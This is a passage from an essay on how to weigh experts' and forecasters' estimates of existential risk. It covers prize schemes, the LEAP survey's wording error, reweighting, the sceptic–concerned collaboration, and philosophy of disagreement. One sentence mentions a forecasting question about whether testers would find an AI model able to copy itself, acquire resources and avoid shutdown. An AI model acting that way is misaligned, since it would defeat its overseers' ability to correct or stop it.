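They use an example to explain why this might produce honest answers. Three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. A lazy answer is 0, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. The group could settle on any of these numbers, because anyone who alone gives a different one loses the prize. But if two of them know that the third, Anna, always does the modelling, and everyone expects careful modelling to lead to the same number,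 only 500 million can win the prize.

Their experiment supports the claim about effort. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather for the end of that month. The researchers randomly split them into three groups and promised the first prizes for accuracy, the second prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third a lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person gave, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. However, the questions were about the next few weeks, and a diligent person could look up most of what she needed to answer them.

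The argument assumes that careful people arrive at the same number, which is a problem for extinction. In a more formal version, a forecaster's best report is a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from the others, with the prize determining the weight on the others. If everyone's information is unbiased, she expects them to agree with her, so she reports her own estimate. But a biologist who puts the risk at 10%, expects the superforecasters to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth should report (10% + 9 × 1%) / 10, or 1.9%.

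Karger and colleagues recognize this danger but argue that nobody has a reason to expect bias from a panel with a strong forecasting record. That argument is reasonable for oil prices, but no panel has a record of forecasting extinction, and the experts in the XPT knew that many superforecasters considered them alarmist.

Specialist knowledge has a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster finds an obscure article and thinks each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%, so she should use it. If the article takes years of training to understand and each person's chance is only 1%, the other team misses it about 60% of the time, and she does better to ignore it.

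The same researchers also asked two teams, each with a dozen forecasters, to estimate how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams' estimates converged, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because the payment rewarded convergence.

The XPT also paid people for guessing one another's forecasts, but it sensibly asked for their own beliefs about extinction separately, with no payment for accuracy. The institute mostly reported the unpaid beliefs. A companion proposal, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), would apply the same kind of scoring to other things nobody can check, such as how insightful an explanation is or how much a policy would reduce a risk. Those scores would also partly reward knowing one's colleagues.

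### When 23% was a head count

The first report on LEAP, the institute's repeated survey, originally presented a prediction about people as a prediction about the world. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description. Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, noticed the discrepancy, and titotal worked out how much it could matter in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

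Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to say so even if it doesn't. Her best answer to the question is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. If she instead answers 23% with the same opinion of the panel, her own probability of rapid progress is only about 4%. If she thinks 60% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and none would say "rapid" otherwise, an answer of 23% implies a probability of about 38%. Readers can't tell from the published figure which of these probabilities an expert holds.

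The panelists may also not have answered the question as written. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages and did not repeat the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it, and the institute's own staff had described it incorrectly in two different ways.

The institute corrected the wording throughout the report in 2025. Karger defended the question itself because researchers can score it in 2030, when people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid. He added that the answer separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert thinks peers will say. He also said that the report's main findings didn't depend on the question, and titotal agreed. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and then asking about the panel as well, so that researchers get both the expert's own belief and an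 answer they can score.

Asking about other people's views does have one advantage unrelated to scoring. A commenter on titotal's post noted that survey researchers use such questions when people might be embarrassed to give their own view. A virologist who won't give 5% as her own estimate may be willing to say that her colleagues would. Testing the question on a few people first would probably have caught LEAP's mistake. AI Impacts does this by having testers fill in its survey while saying aloud what they think each question means.

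### Reweighting the answers

Once the answers are in, organisers can still correct for having too many people of one kind. Suppose a sample holds 60 members of the existential risk community and 40 outsiders. Half of the members and 10% of the outsiders put some risk above 10%. That is 30 people and 4 people, so the raw share is 34%. If the frame consists of 10% members and 90% outsiders, the organisers should count each group in those proportions instead:

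0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 10% = 14%

This weighting reduces precision. Each outsider now counts 13.5 times as much as each member, and the 100 answers give about as much precision as 49 from a sample with the right proportions. The organisers also have to know that members make up 10% of the frame. Respondents can say whether they belong, but someone has to look up the others, as AI Impacts did for some of its non-respondents. Worry about extinction is harder to weight for, because organisers can't look it up on a person's university web page.

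Reweighting assumes that the members who answered are typical of all members, and likewise for outsiders. It fails if, within each group, people's beliefs affect whether they answer. The sample above could have come from very different sampling frames, depending on how much more or less likely worried people (those whose estimates are above 10%) were to answer than others in their group.

| Worried people's chance of answering, relative to others | Members who are worried | Outsiders who are worried | Whole frame |
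|---|---|---|---|
| One third as high | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| The same | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Three times as high | 25% | 3.6% | 5.7% |

The sample has the same 34 worried people and the same 14% in all three cases. Researchers could distinguish the cases only with answers from people who refused at first, so the subsample is worth paying for.

Reweighting may also make an estimate less accurate if members are more worried because they have studied the hazard, since it discards most of what they learned. A weighted share describes the opinion of the people on the list, and it is worth publishing next to the separate figures for each group.

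### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Even a perfectly representative study wouldn't explain why its participants disagree. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to try to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The organisers found the eleven concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then through a wider search.

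Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists.

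The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out that spring, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments.

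The institute considers this moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides hadn't understood each other. I think it is fairly strong evidence in the sceptics' case, since they did most of the reading. However, they had all been through the XPT's months of argument and still gave estimates below 1%, so recruitment had probably excluded anyone easy to persuade.

(The project also shows what quotas do to an average. At the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried of the others 2.4%, so the median of all 22 was 2.2%. With one more concerned person and one fewer sceptic, it would have been higher, and nobody would have changed their mind.)

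The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap, on average. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

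They disagreed much more about the long run, but both sides thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and widened the question to include outcomes such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

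The two groups had different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that when a more intelligent species, such as ours, arrives, it has often wiped out less intelligent ones. For both groups, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of new evidence, but the same result could appear if members of each group copied one another's views.

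Scientists in other fields who try adversarial collaboration seldom convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had done it, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The method takes a lot of each participant's time, and 22 people can't represent any profession, but it is still the best way to learn which disagreements come from missing information.

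### Saying who paid

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't change the estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues disclose the funding and referrals they received from Open Philanthropy, so readers can take them into account. AI Impacts argues that it has little reason to please its funders, because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. This is a good reply to the charge of slanting the answers, but it doesn't address donors' influence on which questions get asked.

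Readers may not adjust enough for the biases a study discloses. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had some volunteers advise others on the value of a jar of coins, and paid the advisers more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive suggested even higher values, and the guessers discounted the advice too little.

Participants' affiliations are more useful than the funder's name, because readers can use them to recalculate the results. A study can report how many of its respondents work for existential risk organisations, have received grants from the funder or know the organisers, and give the median estimate with and without them. Rob Bensinger's survey gave enough detail about employers for readers to compare the medians with and without his colleagues. In a small study, these details can identify people, and experts who agreed to answer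 only because they would be anonymous may then refuse the next invitation.

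## Should knowing who made an estimate change your own?

Publishing a list of respondents' employers is only useful if readers ought to care where an estimate comes from. The standard objection to caring is that a belief's origin doesn't make it false. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the genetic fallacy. August Kekulé said he got the idea that benzene molecules are rings from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept it because experiments support it. Likewise, a researcher may fear engineered viruses because of a novel he read at fifteen, but that doesn't make the viruses any less dangerous.

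Kekulé's colleagues could test his idea, but most readers of an extinction estimate can't test the estimate. Their main evidence is that a clever person believes it, so it matters how that person came to believe it. If the person would have believed it whatever the actual risk, the belief is no evidence of the risk even when it is correct, just as a thermometer stuck at 30 degrees can't be used to learn the temperature of a room that is at 30 degrees.

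White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes the cause of a belief from its grounds. He believes, for example, that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and this memory both causes and justifies his belief. The novel caused the researcher's belief without justifying it. If the novel still explains his estimate, a reader with no other evidence learns something about the researcher from that estimate but nothing about viruses.

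### Ten worried experts

Bayes' rule shows how much a person's belief in a claim should change yours. It multiplies the odds you gave the claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the person's belief is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that a hazard poses either a high risk or a low one, and that you assign the high risk a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Of the people who study the arguments, 30% end up worried if the risk is high, and 10% if it is low. You pick one of these people at random, and she is worried. The likelihood ratio is 30/10, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 19 and your probability rises to about 14%. If she had been calm, the ratio would have been 70/90, and your probability would have fallen to 3.9%.

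Suppose a journalist wants a worried expert and calls people until he finds one. In a field of any size he will succeed whether the risk is high or low, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and your credence should stay at 5%. This is true even if he finds the same expert you would have drawn at random, with the same honesty and the same reasons. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, gives the example of a juror who knows that a lawyer will seek out experts for her side. The juror can discount their testimony without thinking that any of them is biased.

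A reader needs to know what share of the people who studied the subject became worried. Suppose a newspaper prints the names of ten worried experts. If only those ten ever studied the subject, the evidence favours a high risk by 59,000 to 1. If a hundred people studied it and the other ninety are calm, the evidence favours a low risk by more than 100,000 to 1. Both figures assume that the experts made up their minds independently, which is generous. The evidence favours neither side when about 19% are worried.

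Most real cases lie between a random draw and a hand-picked witness.

| How you came across a worried person | Likelihood ratio | A 5% credence becomes |
|---|---|---|
| You drew her at random from people who studied the arguments | 3 | 14% |
| A newspaper quoted her, and it is ten times as ready to quote a worried person as a calm one | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| You drew her at random, but half the group was worried beforehand and would have stayed so whatever they read | 1.2 | 5.9% |
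| Somebody picked her because she was worried | 1 | 5% |

Critics think existential risk research resembles the group in which half the members were already worried. In that group, 65% of people are worried if the risk is high and 55% if it is low, so finding a worried member is only weak evidence that the risk is high.

In the table, a calm expert who appears in the newspaper is much stronger evidence than a worried one. The calm expert's likelihood ratio is 0.4, which lowers your credence from 5% to 2.1%. By the same reasoning, an engineer's alarm should count for more if her employer rewards calm, as NASA did before the Challenger accident.

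The 30% and 10% are invented, and nobody can measure the real figures, because there is only one world and its risk is either high or low. Someone who thinks the arguments would be just as persuasive in a safe world as in a dangerous one should set both figures at 30%. Then even a perfect random sample of the people who have studied the subject would not change her credence. Whether the arguments would be equally persuasive in both worlds is probably the deepest disagreement about how to read expert surveys, and a better survey can't settle it.

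### Why most philosophers of religion believe in God

Philosophers have had this argument about their own profession. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols argued in 2013 that work in the field was too partisan, polemical and narrow, and blamed cognitive biases and the influence of religious groups. Helen De Cruz surveyed philosophers of religion about their histories and concluded that factors such as upbringing and education influence their philosophical views. She concluded more tentatively that this ought to worry them.

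If most of the specialists already believed when they started, the ones who changed their minds are more informative than the 72%, but the number who left each side has to be compared with the number who started there. Suppose that 80 of 100 specialists began as believers, and that ten of them stopped believing while five of the other 20 started. More people moved away from belief than towards it, yet the arguments persuaded 25% of the unbelievers and only 12.5% of the believers. A study of existential risk researchers would also need to count how many began on each side and how many from each side changed their minds.

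### The thousandth argument

A reader who can follow the arguments might reasonably ignore who makes them. Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Samotsvety and Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagreed about this online in 2023. Sempere put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 10%, and thought that estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably incorrect.

Sempere complained that the arguments themselves had been selected, because no community had worked as hard on the case against AI risk as a small one had on the case for it. One of his colleagues compared this with Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith far outnumber its full-time critics. A fair-minded newcomer who reads both sides will therefore find that the defenders have an answer to everything. People who think the case for AI risk is nonsense rarely stay to argue. If pressed, they would probably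 raise weak objections that the other side could easily rebut, though those objections might be much better if they had to work on them for years.

Bensinger replied that people had been arguing about AI for decades, in both directions, and that having ten times as many people on one side matters a lot when they are looking for the tenth argument but much less when they are looking for the thousandth. A reader who suspects a slanted selection can spend a few more minutes searching for the other side's case. He also described how a suspicious reader can become impossible to convince. If a pessimist gives mostly pessimistic arguments, she assumes that he is hiding the hopeful ones. If he gives equal numbers of both, she assumes that he can't really be a pessimist.

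Sempere answered that he wasn't accusing anybody of hiding anything, since medieval scholars produced many proofs of God without a conspiracy. He would still accept strong evidence, such as an experiment or a mathematical proof, and would discount only the vaguer arguments. But he admitted that he might have made himself unable to learn from other people's arguments.

A rough calculation based on the optimizer's curse supports Bensinger's claim that a numerical advantage matters less as a debate gets older, but it also suggests that the advantage fades slowly. Suppose a reader judges each argument with some random error, the arguments on both sides are equally good, and each side publishes the one that looks best. The best-looking of 100 arguments will seem about 2.5 standard deviations (of the reader's error) stronger than it is, and the best-looking of ten about 1.5. The side with 100 arguments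 therefore appears about one standard deviation stronger, even though its arguments are no better. If the numbers grow to 1,000 against 100, its lead shrinks to about 0.7.

If a reader can check an argument completely, she won't misjudge its strength, so she doesn't need to adjust for who made it. This is why it didn't matter that CERN employed one of the physicists who used white dwarfs to argue that its collider was safe. Who made the argument matters more when it is a chain of ten plausible steps about the 2040s, because readers can easily find such a chain convincing even when one of its steps is wrong.

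Bensinger also listed the social pressures he saw in different groups. Academics did best by ignoring the subject. Machine learning researchers, a far larger group than the people who worry about AI, had reason to argue that their work was safe, and even a 10% estimate could make one of them sound crazy. Effective altruists were by then most comfortable with a medium-sized estimate. He concluded that selection was a real but minor factor. He worked in communications at MIRI, which is a reason to discount his judgment that the factor was minor, but anyone can check his point about the thousandth argument.

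### Oxford or Harvard

The same doubts apply to beliefs that a reader already holds. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

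Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes that you should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, where that reason doesn't depend on the belief or the arguments for it. Cohen had such a reason. He thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers, and since their students had reached opposite answers, the mistake could easily have been his. He wasn't entitled to reply that the distinction is sound and that he was therefore lucky to have gone to Oxford.

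She rejects a stricter rule that people must give up any belief unless they can show independently that they are reliable. Nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once, so the rule would leave us believing nothing. Her own rule requires positive evidence of a likely error, as when a volunteer in an experiment learns that the experimenters secretly primed half the participants to misread the data.

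Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI. A woman who moved there for her husband's job and became more worried should trust her new worry less if she thinks her old friends in Boston are just as well placed to judge. She can keep more of it if she has independent grounds for thinking that people in the Bay Area know more, for example because the leading AI companies build their systems there. Vavova's rule applies equally to a professor who has always found the subject silly and works in a department where everyone else does too.

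White suspects that these worries are really about disagreement, and that Cohen was troubled because intelligent people at Harvard thought otherwise. Vavova answers that a belief can be unreliable even when nobody disagrees, because a bias can affect everyone. Normalcy bias could work this way. If a whole society found extinction unthinkable, its members' agreement would be little evidence that extinction was unlikely.

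### What to do about people who disagree

Philosophers are divided about how far people who disagree should move toward each other's views. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view. If you regard someone as your epistemic peer, meaning that you would have thought her as likely as you to be right before you knew her answer, you should give her conclusion the same weight as your own. Otherwise you could compare answers with her on many questions, assume whenever you disagreed that she had made the mistake, and end up convinced that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that the two of you often disagree.

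Critics object that this would force people to suspend judgement on almost every interesting question, because they have clever friends who disagree with them. Elga disagrees, arguing that people on opposite sides of a messy dispute also disagree about many connected questions, so they often wouldn't have counted each other as peers to begin with. This describes the sceptical and worried forecasters in the XPT quite well, since they also disagreed about how fast the world usually changes and how much to trust long arguments. It may explain why neither side changed its view, but it doesn't show that either side was justified in keeping it.

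Thomas Kelly thinks that the original evidence still counts after two peers disagree. In his example, two people with equally good eyes watch a close horse race and see different winners, and he agrees that both should suspend judgement. But when one person has weighed the evidence well and the other badly, he doesn't think that both must move to a view halfway between theirs. That seems right but is hard to apply, because each side in a dispute over extinction risk believes it weighed the evidence better.

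People often avoid changing their estimate by deciding that the person who disagrees is biased. David Christensen, who broadly agrees with Elga, allows this as long as the reason for thinking them biased is independent of the dispute. For example, you might think Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a school music contest, while the man beside you thinks the opposite. If you then learn that he is Aksel's father, you can discount his opinion because fathers are poor judges of their own children, but not merely because you are sure that Kirsten was better.

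Ballantyne points out that if Aksel's father is also a professional contest judge who has trained himself to avoid favouritism, the case for ignoring him fails. So to discount someone's judgment as biased, you need to find a source of bias and also know of nothing that offsets it. With existential risk researchers, the same fact often suggests both a bias and something that offsets it, because ten years at an institute full of worried colleagues is also ten years of studying the subject.

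Ballantyne concludes that people dismiss others as biased much more often than they are entitled to. Psychologists have found that people are quicker to see bias in others than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported in 2002 that Stanford students rated themselves as less prone to a list of biases than the average American. Readers presumably have the same tendency when they decide whose estimates to distrust.

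### Ignoring the numbers

The simplest policy is to give the estimates no weight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend this to governments in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a well-tested theory, or her own record. Astronomers can justify estimates of asteroid risk with past impacts and physics. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, which leaves only the forecaster's record.

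They then show that, in practice, a forecaster's record can't reveal whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If the true probabilities of the questions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, telling the two apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, a common way of marking forecasts, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

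Narayanan and Kapoor's other main reason for expecting high estimates is selection. People become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easy for them to imagine AI changing it for the worse. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and people who already worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor think almost no evidence can change anyone's mind about AI (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1), so they suspect that forecasters mostly report the views they started with.

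If they are right, a reader should go back to the credence she had before she saw any estimates, even if that was as high as 5%. Someone who rejects every published estimate and concludes that the danger is negligible is also making an estimate, with even less to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful. They want governments to choose policies that work across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

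Shendruk gives the popular version of the argument, that averaging many baseless numbers produces a single baseless number. She adds that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. They have, but if any had been right, no columnist would be alive to report it.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for unique and distant events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. She discloses that she manages products at the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she has a stake in the answer.

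Selection effects also shape who doubts existential risk, which is a serious problem for anyone who discounts only the estimates of worried people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. In a footnote, they say they find the reasons to think so less persuasive, and they set them aside because the burden of proof is "asymmetric". People who want the state to restrict others' freedom must justify their estimates, and for now those people are the ones with high estimates. This is a reasonable principle for legislators, at least when a policy restricts someone's freedom, which tracking asteroids, for example, does not. But it gives a reader forming a private estimate no reason to correct for only one set of biases.

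One reader of their essay also asked how they could be so unsure about the risk yet confident that restricting AI development would probably make it worse. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can easily estimate a policy's effect on it either.

### Dividing by a factor

Many people instead take the experts' figure and lower it. Someone who worked at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, described doing this in reply to Sempere. This person found the arguments of very worried people fairly persuasive, settled on a somewhat lower probability than theirs, then lowered it again because of worries like Sempere's, and ended up near 5%.

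Choosing the factor is hard. The gentle filter in the earlier calculation inflated estimates about fivefold, so correcting for it would turn a published 10% into 2%. titotal's main simulation had a median overestimate of 60,000-fold, which would turn the same 10% into 1 in 600,000. A government might spend billions on a 2% risk and nothing on a 1 in 600,000 risk. Vavova holds that no general rule can set the size of a revision, because it depends on how strong the influence was and how sure you are that it affected the belief. She compares it to charity, where people can know that they ought to give without knowing how much.

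Dividing a probability also gives strange results when the probability is large. Eliezer Yudkowsky's p(doom) is above 95%. Dividing 95% by five gives 19%, but dividing the equivalent odds of 19 to 1 by five gives 79%. The two methods hardly differ for estimates of a few per cent. Neither quite follows Bayes' rule, under which you would treat the estimate as weaker evidence, so that your credence moves back towards where it started. If you began at 20%, a heavily discounted estimate of 5% should leave you near 20%.

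The estimator may have already discounted her own number before publishing it, in which case a reader who discounts it repeats the correction. And if worried people know that readers will lower their numbers, they have a reason to inflate them. The 80,000 Hours employee raised this possibility, and another commenter replied that such an incentive could exist but didn't seem to be having any effect.

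### Listening to several groups

A reader who can't settle on a discount can combine estimates from several groups selected in different ways, and hope that their errors partly cancel. Giving equal weight to the XPT's experts (6% for extinction by 2100) and its superforecasters (1%) produces an ordinary average of 3.5%, or a geometric mean of 2.4%. The choice of method makes little difference here, and neither result is far from either group's estimate.

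The result is less stable when the reader adds the public. The college graduates' median was either 5% or 1 in 15 million, depending on the question format. Averaging the powers of ten across all three groups gives 3.1% with the first answer and 0.03% with the second. Ordinary averaging gives 4% and 2.3%, but these are close only because very small estimates barely affect an ordinary average, even when they are right. A reader who includes the public therefore has to decide which answer better reflects what people believe.

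She also has to decide what counts as a group. Someone who listens to AI safety researchers, effective altruists and the staff of grant-funded institutes is hearing from much the same people. Volcanologists were selected very differently, but adding them won't help with AI. The useful groups know something about the hazard and had different reasons for studying it.

Even so, giving the groups equal weight assumes that they are equally good judges, and the evidence for that comes from short-range questions. Readers who think specialists learn something real will give them more weight than readers who think specialists only select each other, so the choice of weights depends on the same dispute about self-selection. The best protection is to choose the groups and weights before looking up what any of them think, as Elga's definition of a peer requires, though anyone who has already seen the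 XPT's medians can't fully do this.
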